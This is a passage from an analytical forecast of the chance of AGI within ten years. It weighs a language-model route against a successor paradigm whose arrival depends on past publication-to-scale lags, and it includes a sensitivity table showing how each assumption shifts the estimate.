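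P(AGI) = p × P(AGI if language models are enough) + (1 − p) × P(D + L + S is short enough)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30 per cent, that language models would in that case have a 60 per cent chance of becoming AGI within ten years, and that the other route has a 14 per cent chance. Language models then contribute 18 percentage points (0.3 × 60) and the other route about 10 (0.7 × 14), for a total of about 28 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of that total comes from language models and doesn't depend on the lags.

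### The choice that matters most

The table starts from the five-case estimate, a 17.5 per cent chance of a scaled successor within ten years, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | New estimate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Every lag is three years | 44% | +26 |
| The idea is published today | 40% | +22 |
| The successor need only match reasoning models (t = 2) | 31% | +14 |
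| Four newer methods added | 24% | +7 |
| AlexNet counted once | 22% | +4 |
| The successor has to match deep learning (t = 16) | 12% | −5 |
| Q-learning's lag corrected to 24 years | 9% | −9 |
| The successor has to match multi-layer networks (t = 59) | 4% | −13 |

The forecast depends most on which past lags are assumed to resemble the successor's. For an idea not yet published, if a share q of the plausible lags are three years and the rest are longer than ten, the forecast is q × 44 per cent. Each increase of ten percentage points in q therefore raises the forecast by 4.4 percentage points.

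Whether the idea has been published matters nearly as much, and the two choices reinforce each other. An idea that appears in 2026 would reach scale in 2029 if it had a three-year lag, making the ten-year chance 100 per cent, or in 2049 if its lag were like that of convolutional networks, making the chance zero.
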